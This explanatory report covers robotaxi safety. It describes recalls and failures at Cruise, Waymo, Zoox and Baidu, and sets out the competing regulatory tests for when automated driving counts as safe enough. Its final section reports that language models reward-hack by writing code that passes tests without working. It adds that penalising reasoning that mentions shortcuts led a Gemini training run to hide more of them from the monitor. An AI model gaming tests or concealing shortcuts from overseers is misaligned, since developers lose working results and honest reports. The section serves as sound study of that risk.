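On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise robotaxi. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over, and Autoblog (2023) reports that it dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

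Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision either by pulling over, which they often did to avoid blocking traffic, or by staying where they were. The software chose partly by where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. It mistook this collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over, a safety measure that carried the countervailing risk of dragging someone.

The robotaxi's first impact is an unresolved risk, since a human driver might well have hit the pedestrian too. The dragging is an induced risk, because most drivers who knew they had just hit someone would have stayed where they were. Crash statistics count both as a single injury crash.

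Cruise estimated that a similar event would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*. At Waymo's current pace of about 200 million miles a year, a fault that rare would occur 2 to 20 times a year. By the rule that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a repeat before engineers could be 95% confident that a repair had lowered the rate at all.

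Cruise wrote a software update and said that a car running it would have stayed still. It never tested the update in driverless service, and the company had shut down by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Zoox found a similar weakness in its own software. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stopped car might, in rare cases, start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it.

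### School buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In September 2025, some Waymos began stopping for buses and then driving on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a 20 August software release that changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. An older feature made the cars get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was obstructing the school bus, so the car drove past it. The older feature had not caused this problem before the release, so this is the kind of combination Cook warns about.

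Waymo received 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November and reported no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the car first stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Remote assistance is meant to help when the software is uncertain, but here the assistant made the error. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, so only the cause of the Waymo's failure was new.

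In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The repair was incomplete, but it could still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which Waymo drove roughly two million miles a week, or 18 million miles. It drove at least 100 million miles over the following year. If 60% of the incidents happened in that year, the rate per mile fell by almost three-quarters. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time.

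### Floods, road works and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water and classified it as possibly too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. The fault was in the car's response to the water, so better sensors would not have helped. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall in May.

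Waymo's software has also failed at road works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases, which all happened on three days. In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing motorway ramps. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that the software sometimes failed to recognise road works and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard. If one Waymo misreads a row of cones, the next to reach them is likely to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence that the next driver will repeat it.

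Waymo updated the software in June and resumed motorway driving on the 25th. Its cars then had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three happened after Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. None of the 11 led to a collision or injury, but California's vehicle regulator called Waymo's driverless motorway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then stopped driving on motorways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, although it did not yet have a permanent repair.

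Waymo's other recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo correctly stopped at an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the software stopped following the instruction. The car moved off and collided with another vehicle. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there. Waymo completed that repair on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

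Zoox issued a recall after one of its empty cars drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Nobody had marked the scene with cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the car braked hard, steered away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind, and it updated all 105 cars by 15 July.

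A week earlier, NHTSA (2026) had written to every developer of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency rejected the excuse that these were rare "edge cases". The letter gives no totals, so it does not show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often per mile than human drivers do.

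### When a whole fleet stops

Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 cars, and each car breaks down once in 1,000 days on average. In one fleet the breakdowns are independent, and in the other a shared fault stops every car on the same day.

| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in 1,000 | 5 or 6 cars | 1,000 cars |

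Clearing the road also takes far longer after a shared failure. Suppose the company has ten recovery crews and each takes half an hour to remove a car. If cars fail one at a time, each blocks the road for half an hour, so 1,000 failures add up to 500 hours of blockage. If all 1,000 fail together, the crews clear 20 an hour, so the last car waits 50 hours and the average car about 25. The total is then about 25,000 hours, 50 times as much.

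San Francisco had a milder version on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes the car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them.

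Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., roughly an hour after the backlog began. At least 63 cars needed someone to retrieve them, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority.

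A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly remote assistance can become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and ten assistants take 30 seconds to answer each one. They can answer 1,200 an hour, so waits are short. A power cut then makes each car send a request after every six minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only 1,200 an hour, or one per car every 40 minutes, so each car drives for six minutes and then waits for 34. At any moment about 85% of the fleet is stopped, even though the software has not changed and no car has broken down.

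Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not faulty software in the cars. Waymo has not made public how many assistants it has for each car, and it declined to tell the city's supervisors at a hearing in March 2026. After asking several companies about their remote operators, Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA that practices varied and that the industry was "deeply opaque" about them.

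More remote assistants would not help a car that had lost its connection. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo blames the backlog for the delays. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes an earlier case in which 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre and caused a traffic jam. Stopped robotaxis can also trap one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

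In Wuhan, China, the fault seems to have been in the robotaxi system itself. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways, some in fast lanes (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). One passenger was stuck for nearly two hours (Insurance Journal, *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, 2026).

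Police reported no injuries, although Cress's *Mass robotaxi malfunction halts traffic in Chinese city* mentions a video that appears to show a resulting collision. The police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, so outsiders could not tell whether a software update, a central server or a lost connection had stopped the cars. Each cause would need a different repair.

### Harm that crash rates leave out

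The stoppages in San Francisco could endanger people without a crash. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, reports that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

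The city could count such delays more systematically by matching its dispatch records, which contain the times of emergency calls and arrivals, with Waymo's logs of the time, place and length of each stop. This would show how often a stopped robotaxi was in an emergency crew's path. The city has asked regulators to make the stoppage data public, but Waymo claims that most of it is confidential. Incident reports alone are unreliable, because staff deal with the emergency first and the paperwork later. Those reports show 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. To calculate a risk ratio, the city would also have to record how often human-driven cars block its crews.

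Robotaxis also injure test drivers. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported on federal workplace data showing dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in the previous year. According to Engadget's summary, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, the injuries included sprains and whiplash, and the most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist. Comparisons of driverless crash rates leave these injuries out because the cars had a person at the wheel and hard braking is not a crash.

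Regulators could divide the injuries by hours of test driving and compare the result with the rate for bus or taxi drivers. Companies would first have to report every injury, because the current reporting rules are narrow and leave the workplace data incomplete. Dozens of mostly minor injuries a year would not cancel out the benefit to other people, since Waymo's own figures imply about 840 fewer injury crashes by mid-2026. But this transfers risk from the public to workers, as at French nuclear plants.

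Crashes that a robotaxi causes without touching anyone are the hardest to count. In one case, an SUV hit a pickup truck near the Golden Gate Bridge while trying to get around a stopped Waymo. Robotaxis record their surroundings, so regulators could require companies to report any crash within, for example, 100 metres of a robotaxi that had just braked hard or stopped in a traffic lane. Investigators would still have to judge whether the robotaxi caused the crash. Human-driven cars keep no such recordings, but fixed cameras at a sample of junctions could record crashes near both kinds of car.

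Illegal passing of school buses would be much easier to compare. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, whether a person or software is driving. If schools also counted the vehicles that stopped, they could calculate what share of robotaxis and what share of human drivers fail to stop. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

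### One repair for every car

Shared software lets a company repair a whole fleet much faster than anyone could correct the habits of as many human drivers. Waymo updated 3,067 cars for the school-bus fault in 12 days, whereas about 84,000 Dodge Ram trucks still had dangerous Takata air bags eight years after their recall. Waymo owns its cars, so it did not have to persuade anyone to visit a dealer.

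The same route can carry a fault to the whole fleet, as it did when the August release reached Waymo's cars. The blog Unintended Consequences says hacks can spread this way too, whereas one person's bad driving generally doesn't spread. None of the recalls described here involved an attack, so they give no basis for estimating how likely one is.

A fast repair is also not necessarily a successful one:

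| Fault | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise pulls over after hitting a person | Software, 2023 | Cruise shut down without using it in driverless service |
| Waymo passes school buses | Software, November 2025 | Most incidents came later, but no citations since March 2026 |
| Waymo enters flooded roads | Driving restrictions, April 2026 | Permanent repair still in development in May 2026 |
| Waymo enters motorway road works | Software, June 2026 | 11 more closed-lane incidents in October and November |
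| Zoox drives into smoke | Software, July 2026 | Only one known event, so too rare to judge quickly |
| Waymo stops obeying a hidden officer | Software, November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The motorway repair failed, and the school-bus repair worked only partly at first. In both cases the recall described a particular software error, but cars could still make the same dangerous manoeuvre for other reasons, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Restricting where the cars drive is more reliable if the restriction covers every dangerous place. Waymo's limits of 6 November did not cover them all, and the risk on motorways was removed only when the cars stopped using them.

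Companies can also release updates to a few cars first, but this mainly catches common faults. Waymo received 12 school-bus citations in about 18 million miles, or one every 1.5 million miles. If it had tried the August release on 5% of its fleet for a week, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles and had a 6% chance of receiving a citation. Keeping half the fleet on an older version for longer would limit the damage from a bad update, but it would also delay good updates for half the cars.

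## Rules for deciding when automated driving is safe enough

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they have also driven past stopped school buses and blocked ambulances. Whether a government should allow a fleet with that record depends on the test it uses, because the same fleet can pass some tests and fail others.

### The competing tests

Positive risk balance is the requirement that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. It comes from *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission appointed by the German transport ministry (BMVI). Under rule 2, the government may license automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which means the risk ratio must be below 1. Rule 3 accepts the risks that technology cannot avoid, as long as the overall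 balance is positive. The car industry usually cites only the balance, but the commission wrote 18 other rules, including rule 5, which calls for cars that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

French railway engineers have a similar rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". The total risk of a new system must be no higher than that of a comparable existing one. "Globally" means that one kind of accident may become more common if another becomes rarer by at least as much. A new system can pass by being only as safe as the old one, whereas the German rule requires an improvement.

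British safety law generally requires companies to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), an idea that goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a coal miner. A company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, a company must fit a £10 million sensor that would prevent five deaths, at £2 million per death, but could refuse if the sensor cost £10 billion. The rule does not compare automated vehicles with human drivers, so a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers could fail because its owner had skipped a cheap improvement.

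Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for driverless cars. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than they would be without them. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the first aim is more demanding because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

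Engineers and American regulators mostly rely on a fifth standard, absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace it through ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics. A risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves most of the decision to whoever applies the definition. In practice, engineers list the hazards and reduce the risk from each until none seems unreasonable.

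### One fleet, different verdicts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in a country kill 1,000 people a year, 20 of them child pedestrians. A driverless fleet replaces the human drivers and kills 500 people a year, 40 of them child pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 500 a year because 20 more child pedestrians die but 520 fewer other people do.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
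| Positive risk balance | Pass | Total deaths halve |
| French railway rule | Pass | Total deaths halve |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Depends on the cost of a remedy | A cheap way to protect the children would be compulsory |
| Careful and competent driver | Probably fail | Such drivers would not double the danger to children |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends on the cause | Regulators can act against a specific defect |
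| No group worse off | Fail | Child pedestrian deaths double |

Under British law, it is unclear whether the fleet is safe enough even when only total deaths are counted. If careful and competent drivers would have killed only 400 people on the same roads, the fleet misses the Act's first aim but easily meets the second. Under draft principle 6, the government should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the draft does not define "disproportionate". Doubling the risk to children while halving it for everyone else sounds disproportionate, though a manufacturer could argue that 20 extra deaths are not out of proportion to 520 lives saved.

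Under the American standard, the reason for the children's deaths matters more than their number. If the software often fails to recognise small pedestrians, NHTSA can treat that as a defect and seek a recall, even though the fleet halves total deaths. If the deaths have no common cause, there may be nothing to recall. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the opposite example of a fleet that drives as well as the average 18-year-old. If it had no identifiable defect, it would pass the test of unreasonable risk. It would still fail positive risk balance, because most drivers are older and safer, so the fleet would make the roads more dangerous.

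Protecting one group can also increase deaths in another. Suppose the company keeps its cars off streets near schools, which prevents the 20 extra child deaths but gives up a tenth of the benefit to everyone else. The fleet then saves 468 other people instead of 520. Those 52 additional deaths outnumber the 20 prevented, so total deaths rise by 32. NHTSA was willing to accept this kind of exchange when it allowed gentler air bags. Software that recognised children better would avoid the exchange, so the first question is whether such a repair is possible and how long it would take.

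### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept positive risk balance as necessary but argue it is not sufficient. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses, and they expect the public would reject it. Their first additional condition is therefore that a fleet should not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert report for the European Commission, likewise recommend that no category of road user should face a higher risk.

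Koopman and Widen's second condition concerns negligence. If a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone, they want the law to treat it as it would treat a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. Courts judge a particular act, so a person who has saved 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide", and a good average safety record should not excuse a company either. Koopman and Widen also want companies to count crashes that were not their cars' fault, because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car without ever being legally to blame.

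The third condition is that companies repair known defects. Regulators already work this way, since a recall concerns a specific fault and not a vehicle's overall crash rate. Koopman's later essay lists having no unresolved, recallable defects as a separate requirement. Taken literally, this would have kept Waymo's cars off flooded roads and motorways until the company had a working repair. Waymo's driving restrictions were meant to do roughly the same thing.

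A favourable total can also hide a harmful component, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance. Automatic emergency braking cuts that to 70, and a self-driving feature then raises it to 90. The manufacturer can truthfully report 10% fewer crashes than ordinary cars, although the self-driving feature increased crashes by 29%. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 study by Noah Goodall, which estimated that early users of one partial automation system crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

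Koopman proposes a general rule that sets a minimum standard for each kind of safety and requires a fleet to meet all of them. He borrows the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. Success on one standard cannot make up for failure on another, but once a fleet meets them all, nobody should hold it back in the hope of perfection.

The school-bus example is persuasive, partly because it is so extreme. The engineering failure seems obvious, and most readers will assume that someone could fix it. The argument is weaker when no fix exists, because rejecting the fleet then means accepting the deaths of more people, who have less in common. Koopman and Widen also mix the prediction that the public would reject such a fleet with the claim that it would be right to do so, and they offer little survey evidence for the prediction.

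The condition also depends on how regulators divide people into groups. Koopman and Widen give ten examples, including road workers, older people and people with darker skin. If regulators tested 20 groups at the 5% significance level, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers for every group would have a 64% chance of looking worse for at least one (1 − 0.95^20, if the tests are independent). Regulators would have to choose the groups in advance and decide how large an increase in risk matters. Koopman's later wording, "no substantive increase", allows for small increases but leaves "substantive" undefined.

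### The cost of waiting

Each month that the hypothetical fleet is held back for a repair, about two fewer children die but about 43 more other people do. The German commission also recognised that delay can cause harm. Under its rule 6, introducing automated driving may be an ethical duty if it would prevent harm.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND make the fullest case against delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They projected American road deaths over several decades under many combinations of assumptions, including how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the software improves. Early release saved more lives in every combination in the long term, often more than half a million, and in nearly every combination in the short term.

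A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how such a result arises. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of all driving save 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 400 lives a year, or 2,000 in five years. Later cars that are 75% safer and do half of all driving save 40,000 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 15,000 a year. If early experience on the road brings the better cars forward by one year, it saves 15,000 more lives, far more than the early cars save directly. But if an early scandal delays the better cars by two months, 2,500 more people die, which outweighs the 2,000 lives the early cars save directly.

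The case for early release therefore depends mostly on how it affects later progress. It fails if companies can improve their software just as fast in simulation and supervised testing, and if early crashes also lead the public or regulators to stop the technology. A backlash is a real possibility. Cruise's driverless service ended within weeks of a single crash, after the company had lost its permits and the public's trust.

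Nobody could confirm from road deaths that a new fleet was 10% safer. If human drivers would have caused N deaths over some distance, the fleet would cause about 0.1 × N fewer, while chance alone shifts the count by about √N. For the difference to stand out at the usual standard of proof:

0.1 × N > 1.645 × √N, so N must be at least 271

At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, showing that automated cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 25 billion miles of driving, or roughly 125 years at Waymo's current pace. A government that adopted the 10% threshold would therefore be relying on predictions. If the predictions were too optimistic, the early cars could be worse than human drivers. Koopman and Widen add that releasing such cars for the sake of later improvement transfers risk from future road users to present ones, who have not agreed to it.

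### How much safety the public wants

Surveys suggest that most people want more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu showed people various death rates and asked whether each was acceptable. Some respondents judged the rates for self-driving cars and others for human-driven ones. According to Koopman and Widen's summary, people might tolerate self-driving cars that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance would require cars about 100 times as safe.

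Waymo's cars have a risk ratio of 0.18 for injury crashes, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. They would meet the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one. But the choice of comparison can matter as much as the threshold. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a fleet could seem to meet the public's demand just by driving on safer roads.

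Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in a later American study also titled *How safe is safe enough?*, found that people demand high levels of safety from automated cars partly because they overestimate their own driving. Someone who believes they are twice as safe as the average driver will see no personal benefit in a car that is only as safe as that. This explains why they may not want to buy or ride in one, but it is a poor reason to ban a car that would replace worse drivers.

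British research shows that the wording of a safety standard matters. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops on the "careful and competent" standard and found moderate support. Participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving test instead. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, but people who answer consultations are not a representative sample.

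Answers to hypothetical questions can also differ from what people do. Few people can picture a risk of one death per 100 million miles, and survey respondents give up nothing by demanding a strict standard. Koopman cites an early 2025 survey in which most respondents feared for their safety with self-driving technology, yet robotaxi passengers keep paying for rides. Their choices are better evidence of what passengers accept, but pedestrians and cyclists share the road with robotaxis without having chosen to. Surveys may be the only way to learn what pedestrians and cyclists would tolerate, even if the exact multiples are not very reliable.

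### Deciding before there are crash data

Before a company first removes the driver, it has no driverless crash record to compare, so it relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The argument starts with a claim, for example that the car will not hit pedestrians at junctions unreasonably often. The company divides that claim into smaller ones about detecting people, predicting their movements and braking in time, then supports each with tests, simulations or analysis.

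Checking hazards one at a time can miss a dangerous total. Suppose engineers find 1,000 separate hazards and reduce each until it causes one death per billion hours. Each looks negligible, but together they cause one death per million hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death every 30 million miles, about two and a half times the American rate of one per 74 million miles that Koopman and Widen cite. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, therefore recommends adding up the risks, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require.

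Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) divides hazards into three layers: those from the equipment, such as a failed sensor; those from the car's driving behaviour; and those from the operation of the service, such as a stuck car. For each layer, the company sets criteria that a release must meet and gathers evidence from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving on public roads. It then judges whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Some of the evidence comes from simulations that compare the car with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Koopman objects that this model reacts only once a danger is visible, whereas a good driver slows down near a playground before any danger appears.

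A safety case can only cover the hazards its writers have thought of, and the company decides what counts as reasonable. Waymo had a safety case in 2025 and still released the software that drove past school buses. Koopman and Widen want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, as makers of other life-critical equipment do. This would make known problems harder to overlook, but it would not guarantee that engineers had found every new one. If a fleet's early crashes are more frequent than the company predicted, or of kinds it had not listed, the company needs to revise its safety case before expanding the fleet.

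### Rules in Britain, the UN and the EU

Britain's Act became law in May 2024, but its safety principles are not yet final. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in June 2026, covering matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding to emergency services. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) reported that the department still had to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final version. techUK, an industry association, supports the draft, but the law firm Stewarts wants stronger wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne say that telling cars to "be considerate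 around" pedestrians seems weaker than requiring them to match a careful driver.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large driverless fleet to supply the data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. Officials will instead assess how a car behaves, on the theory that if each car drives like a careful person, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This is a practical way to judge one car, but it could miss faults that appear only across a fleet, such as hundreds of cars stopping at once in a power cut. The government must also report on the fleet's performance every year, but it will struggle to check the Act's first aim directly without mileage figures for careful drivers.

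The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules combine two of the tests, because manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also require an audited safety management system, a safety case, a data recorder and continuous monitoring. According to meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these requirements than on fixed tests with pass marks. The rules were expected to take effect in about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the British government expected the version it will use to take effect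 in early 2027.

The European Union supported the UN rules and has had its own for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The EU rules also require freedom from unreasonable risk, but they add an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, which is stricter than Britain's rate of about one per 192 million. At 15 mph in city traffic, it is one per 150 million, which is more lenient. A limit per hour therefore allows a slow fleet more deaths per mile, even though slow driving is usually less deadly.

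### Rules in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before putting them on the road. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect appears later. The invented fleet could therefore operate until investigators noticed the pattern of child deaths, whereas the British government could refuse to authorise it if tests revealed the danger. The United States takes part in the UN process under a 1998 agreement, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, but this does not oblige it to adopt the new rules as domestic law.

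The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and certify it themselves. It would also raise the cap on deploying vehicles exempt from federal equipment standards, such as those without a steering wheel, from 2,500 to 90,000, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). Waymo's present cars are not exempt, so they do not count towards the cap. A House subcommittee passed the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, but the full committee had not scheduled a vote by May. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would make manufacturers define the conditions in which their system is safe and forbid them to operate it outside those conditions.

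The draft safety case would have to describe how the system handles pedestrians and cyclists, and companies would have to report their mileage every quarter, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). These reports would supply much of what researchers need to compare operators. The main objection is that no independent party would have to approve the safety case. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) describes a letter in which an association of small-business truckers opposes the bill partly for this reason.

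The administration is also changing the rules without Congress. It has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July 2026, it was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported. Under such requirements, NHTSA might not have to show that a particular piece of software was defective before acting against a fleet that passed school buses or ignored road closures.

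## Training language models: fixing one fault and measuring the others

A software update led some of Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. Companies that make language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run a similar risk whenever they retrain one. The same billions of adjustable numbers produce all of a model's answers, so training that corrects one fault can unintentionally change other behaviour.

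### How a penalty can miss its target

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

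Language models sometimes score well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use software to search this reasoning for signs of shortcuts.

In a hypothetical example, an honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. Each pass earns one point, and the developers deduct a point whenever the written reasoning mentions a shortcut.

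| Attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | −0.1 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 0.9 |

Training will then favour unmentioned shortcuts, which score better than honest work. If the developers instead deducted a point for the shortcut itself, honest work would score best as long as the grader caught more than 30% of shortcuts.

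### Google's accidental penalty

Google found a real case of this while preparing Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in October 2026. Its announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage with the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

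| Measurement | Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Words related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% | Their level at the start |
| Reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All reward hacks at that stage |

Certain words appeared 61% less often, but this does not mean that the model took 61% fewer shortcuts. The proportion of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, which could happen even if the number of shortcuts fell.

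These percentages therefore do not determine the total. The next table starts from 1,000 shortcuts and shows the outcome at the end of training under three assumptions.

| Stage and assumption | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |
| End, if mentioned shortcuts fell by 61%, like the words | 346 | 198 | 544 |
| End, if the total stayed the same | 636 | 364 | 1,000 |
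| End, if the total rose by 26%, like the features of solutions | 801 | 459 | 1,260 |

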